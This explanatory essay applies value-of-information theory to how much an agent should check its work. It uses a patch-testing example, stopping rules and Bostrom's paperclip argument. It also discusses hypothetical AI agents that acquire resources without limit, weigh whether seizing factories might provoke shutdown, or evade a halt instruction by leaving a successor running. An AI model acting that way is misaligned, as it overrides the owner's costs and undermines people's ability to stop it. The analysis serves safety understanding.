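# How much should an agent check its work? Value of information as the standard for proportionate verification

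## What a check is worth

An agent that has written a software patch, a small change meant to fix a fault in a program, has to decide whether to test the patch before handing it over. A human programmer faces this decision, and so does an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. Testing takes time and computing power, but skipping the test risks handing over a patch that does not work. A check, or act of verification, is an action that an agent takes to find out whether it has done a task correctly, such as running a test or redoing a calculation.

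Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, treats a check like any other action. The textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* illustrates this with a fire alarm. Checking for smoke takes 20 units off the agent's reward and brings no direct benefit, yet the best policy includes it once a report has come in, because the agent can then act differently depending on whether it sees smoke.

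The theory's ideal chooser is a maximizer, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility by its own goals and beliefs. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by those goals, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Real agents cannot work all of this out. They are bounded agents, with limited time, memory and computing power, and both thinking and checking use these up. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that economics should replace its perfectly rational "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* brought the same criticism to AI. It argues that no system can be perfectly rational, and that the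 most we can ask of an agent is that its program be the best one its machinery and surroundings allow.

Simon's other proposal was the satisficer, an agent that stops at the first option that meets a set standard. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, call that standard an aspiration level. A satisficing programmer might hand over any patch that passes the project's existing tests, without considering whether another test would be worth running. A maximizer has to consider that, which requires estimating the value of the test's result.

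### The value of one test

The value of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it, before subtracting the cost of getting it. Ronald Howard's *Information value theory* (1966), the classic statement of the idea, combines probabilities with economic stakes to calculate how much it is worth to remove or reduce any uncertainty. In his example, a construction company is about to bid for a government contract and wonders what to pay a spy for the lowest rival bid. It should pay at most its expected profit if it knows that bid minus its expected profit if it doesn't.

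For the patch, suppose that the agent puts the probability of an error at 0.1. The test has a sensitivity of 0.8, which means that it reveals an error with probability 0.8 when there is one. It raises no false alarms, so a sound patch always passes. An error that slips through causes a loss of 100, in whatever unit the agent counts; an error that the agent finds costs 10 to repair, and the agent can repair only what it has found. The test itself costs 1. Leaving that last cost aside for a moment, the possibilities are these:

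| What happens | Probability | Cost without the test | Cost with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, which the test reveals | 0.08 | 100 | 10 |
| Error, which the test misses | 0.02 | 100 | 100 |
| No error | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 10 | 2.8 |

The test lowers the expected cost from 10 to 2.8, so it is worth 7.2. Since it costs 1, the agent should run it, and comes out ahead by 6.2 on average. The two cost columns differ only where there is an error and the test reveals it, which is why the whole calculation shrinks to one line:

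value of one check = probability of error × sensitivity × (loss from an undetected error − cost of repair)

With the numbers above, that is 0.1 × 0.8 × (100 − 10) = 7.2.

Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on. A perfect test, with a sensitivity of 1, would be worth 9. No test of this patch could be worth more, because, as *The Value of Information and Control* points out, imperfect information about something is never worth more than perfect information about it. If only one in a hundred of the agent's patches were wrong, the original test would be worth 0.72 and the agent should skip it. The agent should also skip the test if the loss from an undetected error were below the break-even point of 22.5.

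In the original example, the test finds nothing in 92 runs out of 100 and is still well worth running. This matters for how to read records of agents at work, where many checks are rechecks, second looks at a result the agent already has. A recheck is confirmatory if it leaves the earlier result as it was, and corrective if it finds and corrects an error in it. Rechecking can be worthwhile even when nearly all rechecks are confirmatory. If the error probability in the example were 0.02, more than 98 runs in 100 would come back clean, and the test would still be worth 1.44 against its cost of 1. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much the rare corrective result saves, which a count of clean results doesn't measure.

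Agents built on large language models (LLMs) can run this kind of calculation while they work. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the related decision of whether an agent with an ambiguous request should ask the user a question or go ahead. The agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers, works out how much better its best action would be, on average, with an answer, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, and acts when no question has a positive one.

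The rival method in their experiments was a confidence threshold, which has the model keep asking questions until it is, say, 90 percent sure. This rule ignores how much a mistake matters. To show the effect, the researchers mixed two guessing games, where naming the right animal earned 1 point and giving the right medical diagnosis earned 10. An equally uncertain agent has reason to ask more questions in the diagnosis game. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best-tuned threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

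Applying this to verification calls for two cautions. The experiments covered only questions about what a user wants, asked before the work, and not checks made after it, though the arithmetic is the same. The probabilities also came from the language models themselves (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025), so the rule is only as good as their estimates. A coding agent that badly misjudged how often its patches fail would miscalculate the value of checking them, even with the correct formula.

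### When a check is worth nothing

A check has no value when no result could change what the agent does. Suppose the deadline has arrived and the agent will hand over the patch as it stands. A test might still find an error, but the agent would do nothing about it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the general point that information has zero value to you if you know it will never affect any of your decisions.

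Less obviously, a check also has zero value when repairing an error would do more harm than leaving it. If the harm is 5 for an undetected error and 10 for a repair, the one-line formula gives −0.4, because it assumes that the agent repairs every error it finds. A sensible agent would leave this error alone, so the result of the check wouldn't change what it does. In the standard theory, the value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

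That result rests on idealizations, and Bostrom names two of them: agents do not want knowledge for its own sake, and they are not transparent to one another. The first matters for checking because an agent that wanted certainty as an end in itself would have a reason to test a patch it had already handed over. No calculation based on repairs and losses would capture that reason.

Information can also be worth more if it comes earlier, because it can inform more decisions. In the fire alarm example, someone may have tampered with the alarm, and a sensor could detect this. *The Value of Information and Control* values the sensor at up to 1.3 if the agent learns of the tampering only when it decides whether to call the fire department, and at up to 1.7 if it already knows when it decides whether to look for smoke. Likewise, a test result is worth more to a programmer before she builds three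 more changes on top of the patch than after.

A check is also worth nothing when it cannot reveal anything new. Suppose the patch has passed its test, and the agent runs the same test again on the same code under the same conditions. The patch will pass again, because any error that remains is one the test misses. The test has a sensitivity of 0.8 for errors in general, but zero for those that remain after the first run.

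At this point the agent needs an independent check, one whose chance of missing an error does not depend on whether earlier checks missed it. A test that somebody else wrote from the specification, without looking at the first test, may come close. Many second checks are probably only partly independent. An agent that rereads its own reasoning, for example, may well make the same mistake twice, though not every time. Even an independent check is worth less than the first check, because the first check's clean result has already lowered the probability of an error from 0.1 to about 0.02. How that decline should guide a series of checks is a question for optimal stopping, the theory of when to stop spending resources on information and act.

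### Whose costs count

The patch example used a loss of 100, a repair cost of 10 and a test cost of 1 without saying who bears them. A programmer who fixes her own website bears all three. When an agent works for someone else, there are two benchmarks for its checking. The task owner's benchmark is the amount of checking that is worth its cost, given the losses and costs of the person who set the task. The agent's own benchmark is the amount that is worth its cost, given the agent's own goals and beliefs.

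The two benchmarks differ when the agent's goal leaves out costs that the owner bears. Suppose the test is slow, and the waiting and the computing bill together cost the owner 8. The test is worth 7.2, so by the owner's benchmark the agent should hand over the patch untested. If the agent's goal counts only whether the patch works, the test costs the agent nothing and is worth running. Excess verification is checking beyond a benchmark, so here even a single test is excess by the owner's benchmark but not by the agent's.

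An agent can also value a check less than its owner does. If the agent bears only a fifth of the damage, so that it loses 20 rather than 100 from an undetected error, it would value the original test at 0.8 and skip it because the test costs 1. The owner, who values that test at 7.2, would want the agent to run it.

Even when an agent and its owner share the same goals, different beliefs can lead them to value a check differently. If the agent thinks half its patches contain errors, it will value the test at 36. But if the true rate is one in a hundred, each test is worth 0.72 to the owner and costs 1.

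Bostrom similarly argues that one can weigh a technology's costs and benefits only by the values of a specified agent. The mechanized loom made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who stood to lose their trade had good reasons to oppose it. A designer can make an agent account for a particular cost to others by including that cost in its objective. Dong and colleagues did this by penalizing their agent for the user's time and effort each time it asked a question.

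Comparing the two benchmarks also requires a common measure, but standard measures of the value of information can disagree. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* considers two departments that have the same attitude to risk but face different gambles. It ranks the information each could buy by how much it raises expected utility and by the most the department should pay for it. Over a range of moderate risk aversion, the two methods give opposite rankings. They are sure to agree across decisions only if the organization is risk-neutral, meaning that a loss of 100 is exactly ten times as bad for it as a loss of 10. The patch example assumes risk neutrality. An owner who would be ruined by one large failure could not simply add up costs as the example does.

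An AI agent may not choose all of the checking it does. A model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions and decides when to call it again. If the harness sends the model back to work until every test passes, the number of tests in the record partly reflects a rule an engineer wrote, so we learn little about the agent's goals by comparing that number with the agent's own benchmark.

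Some checking, then, is rational for anyone. A maximizer should run the test in the original example, and so should a bounded agent that has the resources; a satisficer will run it too if its standard includes a passed test. The point at which an agent stops doesn't identify its rule either. *Rationality within Reason* (1992) notes that a satisficer stops because what it has is good enough and an optimizer because further search is no longer worthwhile, and that both may stop at the same place. Checking beyond a benchmark doesn't by itself identify a maximizer. It has been claimed that a maximizer would never stop if checking used no resources, but by definition a maximizer never checks beyond its own benchmark, because that would mean taking an option with lower expected utility. It can only exceed the task owner's benchmark, and an agent that is mistaken about its own error rate can do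 that too.

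## The view that a maximizer never has enough confirmation

If a check uses up nothing the agent values and has any chance of leading to a useful repair, the agent's own standard sets no limit on checking. The best-known version is in a footnote to Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*, about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips.

The paper argues that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, including resources. The footnote extends this to an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, which takes very little wire. After making the paperclips, the agent uses some extra resources to test whether they meet the specifications, and corrects any mistake it finds. Each further batch of tests is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

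Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raises the number to a million, in response to the suggestion that we could avoid trouble by giving an AI a limited target instead of asking for as many paperclips as possible. John Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes the central claim that a sensible Bayesian agent, one that revises its probabilities in proportion to the evidence, "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. The agent therefore keeps making paperclips, and Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to work out whether it has failed in some obscure way, such as hallucinating the paperclips or having false memories of making them.

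Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then can't stop it. Soares supposes that the broom runs a program, written by Mickey, that looks for the action with the highest expected score. The broom gets no extra points for adding water once the cauldron is full. But if it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability slightly. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

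The broom's extra pail is a kind of insurance, which can help even if the broom learns nothing from pouring it. A reader of Bostrom's footnote, commenting on the forum post *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, expected the paperclip machine to insure itself the same way by making more than 32 paperclips. That would work if the goal were at least 32, but if the goal is exactly 32, a spare could turn success into failure, so the agent has to check before it changes anything.

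### The argument step by step

Applied to checking, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent is a maximizer, and its only goal is one that it can achieve completely, such as making exactly 32 paperclips.
2. It can never be certain that it has achieved this goal.
3. One more check, followed by a repair if the check reveals an error, always raises the probability of success a little.
4. Nothing else that the agent cares about competes for the resources the check uses.
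5. Therefore, however much the agent has already checked, checking again has a higher expected utility than stopping.

The goal in the first premise must be one the agent can complete, because an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would usually gain more from other actions than from recounting the ones it had already made. The premise also assumes that the agent is a maximizer. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the same assumption for his results but calls it substantive, and he is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimized agent must be a maximizer.

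For the second premise, a commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* points out that finite evidence can't move a Bayesian reasoner from a probability between 0 and 1 to exactly 0 or 1. This applies even to pure calculation, since a machine that has worked out pi to ten decimal places can still assign some probability to having made a mistake.

The formula from the patch example illustrates the third premise. Suppose the broom values a full cauldron at 1 and loses nothing by making a repair. If it assigns a probability of 0.001 to the cauldron not being full, a check with a sensitivity of 0.8 is worth 0.0008. If the check finds nothing, that probability falls to about 0.0002, and a second, independent check is worth about 0.00016. If that also finds nothing, a third is worth about 0.00003. The value keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the argument requires only that it stay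 positive.

However, all the checks the broom could ever run are together worth no more than 0.001, the doubt it started with. If each check cost even 0.0001, the broom would stop after the second. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which Bostrom includes in his footnote. His agent keeps testing if there is "no relevant cost to the agent" and no alternative with a higher expected utility. This is an ordinary stopping problem with the cost set at zero. The usual rule is to stop when the next check costs more than it is expected to gain, so an agent whose checks cost nothing never stops.

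### Why the cost might be close to zero

Checking a parcel before posting it tires people and takes time they could spend on other things. Those who take the paperclip argument seriously have two reasons to think an advanced AI could be different.

One part of this view is that only the agent's own goals determine what counts as a cost to it. Soares points out that the scoring function Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cares about, so flooding the workshop is a serious loss to Mickey but doesn't lower the broom's score. Boredom needn't stop the broom either, since, as Soares says, one can write a program that searches for better actions and never gets bored.

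The other reason, Bostrom argues, is that an agent with mature technology could acquire resources with very little effort. By building and launching one space probe that copies itself, it could settle much of the observable universe. It could use the extra matter for computers, backup systems and defences. He concludes that the agent might go on improving its safeguards indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns, because acquiring more resources would also take less and less effort. An agent that cares less about the distant future than about the present would not necessarily stop expanding, since it would discount the future effort of expansion along with the future gains.

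This second reason supports a larger claim than the broom example does. Soares gives the broom "extra resources lying around", and using those may well have no downside for it. Bostrom's agent acquires more resources, because once it has run every test its present equipment allows, the next one may need a better microscope or a bigger computer, and trying to get either can go wrong.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. One might respond that a superintelligence would face lower costs. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that the costs are low assumes something about what the agent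 wants, yet defenders of the argument usually hold that a superintelligence could want almost anything.

The objection works against a general prediction about superintelligent agents, but it has less force against the footnote, where Bostrom stipulates what the agent wants. An agent that cares only about 32 paperclips doesn't mind using electricity. Gallow also concedes to the defenders that if an agent's desires are picked at random, rational choice is biased towards options that leave less up to chance, though he finds no such bias towards acquiring resources.

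Even an agent with a single goal can have a reason to stop checking, because a check might spoil that goal. Handling a paperclip might bend it. Taking over a power station to run more tests might lead people to switch the agent off and scrap its work. The next check can't be worth more than the remaining doubt, so even a very small risk can outweigh its value. If the remaining doubt is one in a billion, the agent shouldn't run a check that has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the paperclips.

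Bostrom acknowledges such limits. He writes that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks technology that makes this easy, or for one that competes with others of similar power. Tarsney reaches a related conclusion about power in general. The fact that power is useful for many different goals is a better guide to what an agent will do if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The argument for unlimited acquisition is therefore most plausible for an agent that can expand with almost no risk, and much weaker for a program that has to ask its owner for another hour of computing time.

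### Giving the agent other things to do

One way to avoid the conclusion is to have the agent stop checking at a set probability, which makes it a satisficer. Most other replies leave it a maximizer and try to give checking a downside.

The simplest of these is that real agents have more than one goal. People don't check the front door all night, partly because they also want to sleep. Checking has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. An agent that wants 32 paperclips and also wants to know as many decimals of pi as possible will eventually do better by calculating another decimal than by recounting the paperclips.

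That agent stops checking, but it still has a use for every computer it can get. Calculating pi is one of Bostrom's own examples of a goal that could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. So an open-ended second goal solves the problem of endless checking, but not the larger problem of unlimited resource acquisition.

Goals that the agent can complete have the opposite weakness. Suppose it wants 32 paperclips, a full cauldron and a sorted bookshelf. While any of the three is unfinished, checking the others uses time or resources that could go toward finishing it. Once all three appear done, the agent has nothing left to do except check them. Adding more such goals postpones the problem and gives the agent more to check.

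The reply works better if one of the goals is to leave things alone. An agent that values an undisturbed forest loses something whenever it cuts down trees to power its tests, even after it has finished everything else. Mickey could likewise have given the broom a reason to keep the floor dry. But a designer would have to anticipate each such harm and make it count for more than the benefit of the checks that cause it.

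A participant in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, raised the more practical objection that no one would pay the electricity bill for a maximizer that never stopped optimizing. That is a good reason to expect owners to switch such a machine off. But the owner pays the bill, so it restrains the machine only while the machine depends on the owner for power.

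### Hurrying the agent

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He says it would be irrational for her to improve her own mind, develop new technology or hoard resources, because doing any of these would delay the delivery.

This is right until the milk arrives. After that, Sia can check whether she delivered it without delaying anything. If she left it at the wrong house, she can still bring you another quart, and late milk satisfies her goal better than no milk. So she gains a reason to check once the errand seems to be over. Gallow offers the example only to show that some desires give an agent no reason to hoard resources, and it does not solve the problem of endless checking.

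A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggests fixing the problem by giving the machine the goal of making 32 paperclips and halting as quickly as possible. The machine will then keep checking only until halting is worth more to it than removing further doubt. Every extra moment of checking now carries a penalty, and any fixed penalty, however small, will eventually exceed the value of the next check.

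"Halt" is hard to define. Soares discusses a similar problem with an instruction to suspend operations. A system might meet its technical definition of being suspended while a second system it built or started continues the work. The paperclip machine could likewise halt on time and leave a successor to do the counting. Another commenter would count against the machine any resources used by agents acting on its behalf, which solves this problem if the designer can specify who those agents are.

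A fixed deadline looks stronger than a demand for speed. If Sia's goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, she has either succeeded or failed once they are up, so checking after that is worth nothing, as it was for the patch at its deadline.

The deadline limits how long she has a reason to check, but not how hard she checks before then. If she delivers the milk in the first minute, she has nine minutes left, and the goal doesn't limit how much she checks in that time. Nine minutes may not be enough to do much harm, but a fast and capable agent with a year to make a million paperclips would have time to do a great deal. *Superintelligence 12* makes the suitably cautious claim that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to meet should make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable.

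The second premise also applies to the deadline. If Sia can't be certain that she delivered the milk, she can't be certain that the ten minutes have passed, because her clock may be fast. Even if she gives this a probability of only one in a billion, a check after the apparent deadline might still lead to a useful repair, so she should run it if it has no downside at all. The original argument relies on equally remote possibilities, so someone who accepts it for the paperclips has no obvious reason to reject it for the clock. In practice, the smallest downside would be enough to make her stop.

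A strict deadline also has a drawback for the owner. Most people would still want their milk after eleven minutes, but Sia would have no reason to bring it.

### Giving the agent something to lose

Suppose instead that the agent's goal is to produce exactly a million paperclips every year. The agent would always have future production to protect, and drastic forms of checking would put that production at risk. This goal therefore isn't necessarily worse than a single batch, even though the agent is never finished. Taking over the world's factories to recount this year's paperclips could cause an accident or provoke people into shutting the agent down.

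Suppose each successful year is worth 1 and, after many recounts, the agent's doubt about this year's total is one in a billion. Another check is then worth at most a billionth. If seizing the factories has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the agent its next ten years of production, the expected loss is a hundred-thousandth, which is ten thousand times as much. A maximizer would therefore leave the factories alone. An agent whose goal was only to have made a single batch at some point would have no later batches to weigh against the check.

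The calculation rules out dangerous checks but allows harmless ones, such as recounting overnight on computers that would otherwise sit idle. An owner who doesn't pay for the electricity might accept this, and it is far less serious than the catastrophe Bostrom had in mind.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats expansion as risky and staying put as safe. Even if the agent doesn't expand, next year's production could fail because the steel runs out, a rival interferes, or the owner loses interest in paperclips. Extra resources can provide the backup systems and defences that Bostrom describes, and an agent with a century of production ahead has more reason to want them than one that needs 32 paperclips once. A renewed goal could therefore replace the motive to acquire resources for checking with a motive to acquire them for protection.

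Which consideration matters more depends on how powerful the agent is. A large expansion is probably the greatest danger to its future paperclips while people can still stop it, but that danger mostly disappears once no one can. The reply is therefore most convincing for agents of modest power, for which the argument about unlimited acquisition was already weakest.

### Checks that share the suspected fault

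The replies so far all concern the resources that checking uses, and they accept that each further check is worth something. *Superintelligence* uses the possibility of false memories to show that the agent can never be certain, but that possibility also casts doubt on whether each further check is worth anything.

Suppose the agent has counted 32 paperclips and has a remaining doubt of 0.001. This consists of a 0.0009 probability of an ordinary miscount and a 0.0001 probability that faulty vision makes it see 32 paperclips whatever is on the table. It counts again, with a sensitivity of 0.8 to ordinary miscounts, and again gets 32. The probability of a miscount falls to about 0.00018, then to about 0.00004 after another count, and so on towards zero. The probability of faulty vision stays at about 0.0001, because faulty vision would produce the same result every time. The total doubt can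 approach 0.0001 but can't fall below it.

In Bayesian terms, a result is evidence about a fault only if the fault changes how likely that result is. Repeating a check that shares the suspected fault therefore adds nothing, like rerunning the same test on the patch. Making more paperclips may not help either, because an agent that hallucinated the first million could hallucinate the second million in the same way. But an agent that misremembers making the paperclips and still sees normally can check by looking at the table.

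Someone could build a machine that breaks this rule. One commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* imagines a checker that flips coins to find out whether it has 32 paperclips, and halves its doubt after each flip whether the coin lands heads or tails. Such a machine might never stop. But a reasoner with coherent probabilities can't expect every possible result to make it surer, so the machine's endless checking would come from a mistake about evidence, not from maximizing.

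A second camera of a different design, or a person looking at the table, would be a more independent check. Another commenter argues that, after a few good images, the main uncertainty would be whether these objects are what the user meant by paperclips. More images can't settle that, so the commenter expects any reasonably competent machine to ask. Someone replied in the thread that the machine would ask, then do other things too, because something could always raise its confidence slightly.

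Even a new kind of check can't resolve some doubts. The second camera's pictures and the person's answer both reach the agent through its own inputs and memory, so a fault there can affect every result. In another footnote, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent agent might give a significant probability to living in a computer simulation, with another superintelligence generating everything it perceives. If the simulator makes every count come out at 32, counting again can't reveal that the paperclips aren't there.

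A defender could answer that the agent shouldn't be certain of this either. Perhaps the simulator slips up once in a million counts. Then another count has a one-in-a-million chance of detecting the deception, and even if the agent could put things right after discovering it, a doubt of 0.0001 would make the count worth at most one part in ten billion. That is a reason to count again if counting uses no resources and carries no risk, but not if there is any realistic chance of damaging a paperclip in the process. A new instrument would be worth more if it could detect faults that the old one shares with the agent's earlier checks, so a maximizer that fears it is hallucinating has more reason to build unfamiliar equipment than to repeat a familiar test. Whether it should build the equipment still depends on the resources required and what the agent risks to get it.

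## The view that checking should stop when the next check costs more than it gains

If checking has any cost, an agent should stop at some point. On the standard view in decision theory, it should stop when the next check would cost more than it is worth, given what the earlier checks have revealed.

### A run of clean tests

Suppose the agent with the patch can run any number of independent tests. The costs and the sensitivity of 0.8 are the same as before, so the first test costs 1 and is worth 7.2.

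The patch passes the first test. A faulty patch had a 0.2 chance of passing and a sound one was certain to, so the probability of an error falls from 0.1 to 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. A second test is now worth 1.57, which is more than it costs, so the agent runs it. The patch passes again, and the probability of an error falls to 0.0044. A third test would be worth 0.32, which is less than it costs, so the agent hands over the patch.

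If the cost of each test fell by a factor of a million, to one millionth, the agent would run ten tests, eight more than before. It would stop there because the tenth test is worth about four millionths and the eleventh only about 0.8 millionths, which is less than it costs.

The reason is easiest to see in odds, the probability of an error divided by the probability of none. They start at 1/9, and each clean result multiplies them by 0.2, the chance that a test misses an error. When the odds are small they almost equal the probability, so after n clean results the next test is worth about 0.8 × 90 × (1/9) × 0.2ⁿ, which is 8 × 0.2ⁿ. The agent stops when this drops to the cost of a test. Write p for the initial probability of an error, s for the sensitivity, D for what catching an error saves (here 90) and c for the cost of a test. Then, approximately:

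number of tests = log( s × D × p / ((1 − p) × c) ) ÷ log( 1 / (1 − s) ), rounded up

The number of tests depends on the cost only through its logarithm, so for this patch, the agent runs one more test each time the cost falls to a fifth of what it was.

| Cost of one test | Tests the agent runs if all pass | Total cost of those tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 0.006 |
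| 0.000001 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 0.000000001 | 15 | 0.000000015 |
| 0 | no limit | 0 |

Bostrom's argument about the paperclips therefore works only if a test costs exactly nothing. If each test has even a tiny cost, the agent stops after a short run, and the total cost falls as the cost per test falls. Stopping also requires the loss from an undetected error to be finite. An agent that counted the error as infinitely bad would keep testing whatever the cost, but one that counted it as a million times worse than before would again add only about eight tests.

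The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* derives a rule of the same form for proofreading. Each reading of a text has a fixed cost, as does each misprint left in it, and a reading catches each remaining misprint with the same probability. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events) with a known average, the proofreader should stop when the number she expects to catch in the next reading is no more than the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a misprint. With an average of 10 misprints, a catch rate of 0.8 and misprints five times as costly as readings, she should read the text three times. She can fix this number in advance because, under these assumptions, the number of misprints she finds is no evidence of how many remain. If she didn't know the average, finding many misprints would be evidence that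 more remain.

A few extra tests can still cost someone else a lot. Suppose each test costs the agent a millionth but costs the task owner 1. Given the owner's cost, the agent should run two tests, which would leave the owner better off by 6.72 on average. Given its own cost, the agent runs ten if they all pass, and the owner ends up slightly worse off than if the patch had not been tested.

The agent should also run more tests if each one is weak. With a sensitivity of 0.1, it should run 132 tests when each costs a millionth. It should run many more if the tests aren't independent. Suppose that some errors are easy to find and others nearly impossible, with detection probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each clean result then makes it more likely that any remaining error is a hard one, which the next test is less likely to find. At a cost of 1 the agent still stops after two tests,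 but at a millionth it runs about 3,160, because the value of the next test now falls with the square of the number already run instead of by a constant factor. The logarithmic result applies to independent checks of fixed sensitivity, and many real checks are neither independent nor fixed in sensitivity.

A looser limit holds in every case unless tests cost nothing. All the tests together can't save more than 9, the value of a perfect test, so if each test costs a millionth, a sensible plan includes at most nine million of them on average.

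### Free information

A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good covers the case where a check is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. Suppose you are about to bet on a horse, and one body of evidence gives it a different chance of winning than a larger body does. If both figures are correct relative to their evidence, why prefer the one based on more evidence? Good answered in 1967 that a rational agent expects to do at least as well by making a free observation before choosing as by choosing straight away. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

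The proof compares two plans. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one act and live with it whatever the observation would have been. An agent that looks can pick the best act for each possible result, and one of its options is to pick the same act every time. So looking can't make it worse off on average. In symbols, with f(j, k) for the contribution of act j under result k to expected utility:

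sum over k of [ max over j of f(j, k) ] ≥ max over j of [ sum over k of f(j, k) ]

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare an agent who can make a free observation before acting to a government that wants to maximize the nation's total income. If the government can choose the best tax regime for each state separately, total income will be at least as high as under any single national regime. The agent's gain from a free observation is positive unless one act is best whatever the result.

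The theorem has four conditions. The agent must choose by expected utility. It must also revise its beliefs by conditionalization, which means that when it learns something, it adopts the probabilities it had already assigned on the supposition that this was true. Making the observation must not affect anything that the success of the agent's acts depends on. For example, a recount that might bend a paperclip fails this condition. The observation must also be free in every sense. Ahmed and Salow list money, time and opportunity, and add that Good wasn't recommending "constant dithering".

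Some philosophers doubt that these conditions always hold for a rational agent. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock face with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. You can judge its position only to within one step either way, so if it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. For 60 cents each, you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd and another that pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, you should buy neither. But if you look and the hand is at 53, you are left with two even possibilities and one odd one, which makes the losing bet look good. The same happens wherever the hand is, so you should prefer not to look. The case depends on the disputed claim that you can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence you have received. It has little bearing on a test that reports a plain pass or fail, and more on an inspection by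 eye. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that, on the decision theories they consider plausible for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for a single probability, the theorem doesn't extend to such agents.

Wheeler reports that Bayesians traditionally answer supposed exceptions by saying that they involve a hidden cost of learning. Once that cost is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between the quality of its choice and the cost of making it.

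The theorem supports the paperclip argument only when checking has no cost. When checking has a cost, the theorem still guarantees that the value of another count isn't negative before subtracting the cost, but it doesn't guarantee that the value exceeds the cost. For example, the eleventh test of the patch has a positive value, but it is worth less than a millionth.

Even when checks use no resources, applying the theorem to one check after another can go badly wrong. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* mentions cases in which taking one more step always looks better than stopping, so an agent reasoning this way continues forever and receives nothing. Likewise, an agent that always ran one more test before handing over the patch would never deliver it. The paperclip machine avoids this problem because its paperclips already exist and count towards its goal while it checks them. If an agent's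 work has value only once delivered, checking delays that value, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

### When the results conflict

The analysis so far assumes that a sound patch never fails a test, so one failure proves the patch is faulty. But real tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a slow network connection. The agent's confidence in the patch can then rise or fall with each test, so it needs to know both when to stop and accept the patch and when to stop and reject it.

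Abraham Wald developed the theory behind this view during the Second World War. According to an online lecture that Coleman co-wrote, it grew out of a problem that Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis had encountered as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses, for example that a patch is faulty or that it is sound. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. If this ratio lies between two fixed numbers, the tester takes another observation. Otherwise, the tester stops and accepts the hypothesis under which the results are more probable.

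Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, treated the same choice as a matter of costs. At each stage the agent either stops and acts or takes another observation at a cost, and acting wrongly also has a cost. They characterized the best policy under very general assumptions and explicitly solved the case of two actions and a constant cost per observation. The proof that Wald's test is optimal also relies on this approach. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950) explain in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* that their earlier proof used a property of Bayesian solutions for two alternatives and a linear cost.

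To see how the costs set the two limits, suppose that a faulty patch fails the test with probability 0.8 and a sound one with probability 0.2. The agent can hand over the patch, which costs 100 if it is faulty, or rewrite it from scratch, which costs 10 and always produces a sound patch. Each test costs 1, and the results are independent given whether the patch is faulty. If the initial probability of a fault is 0.1, handing over and rewriting both have an expected cost of 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either before testing.

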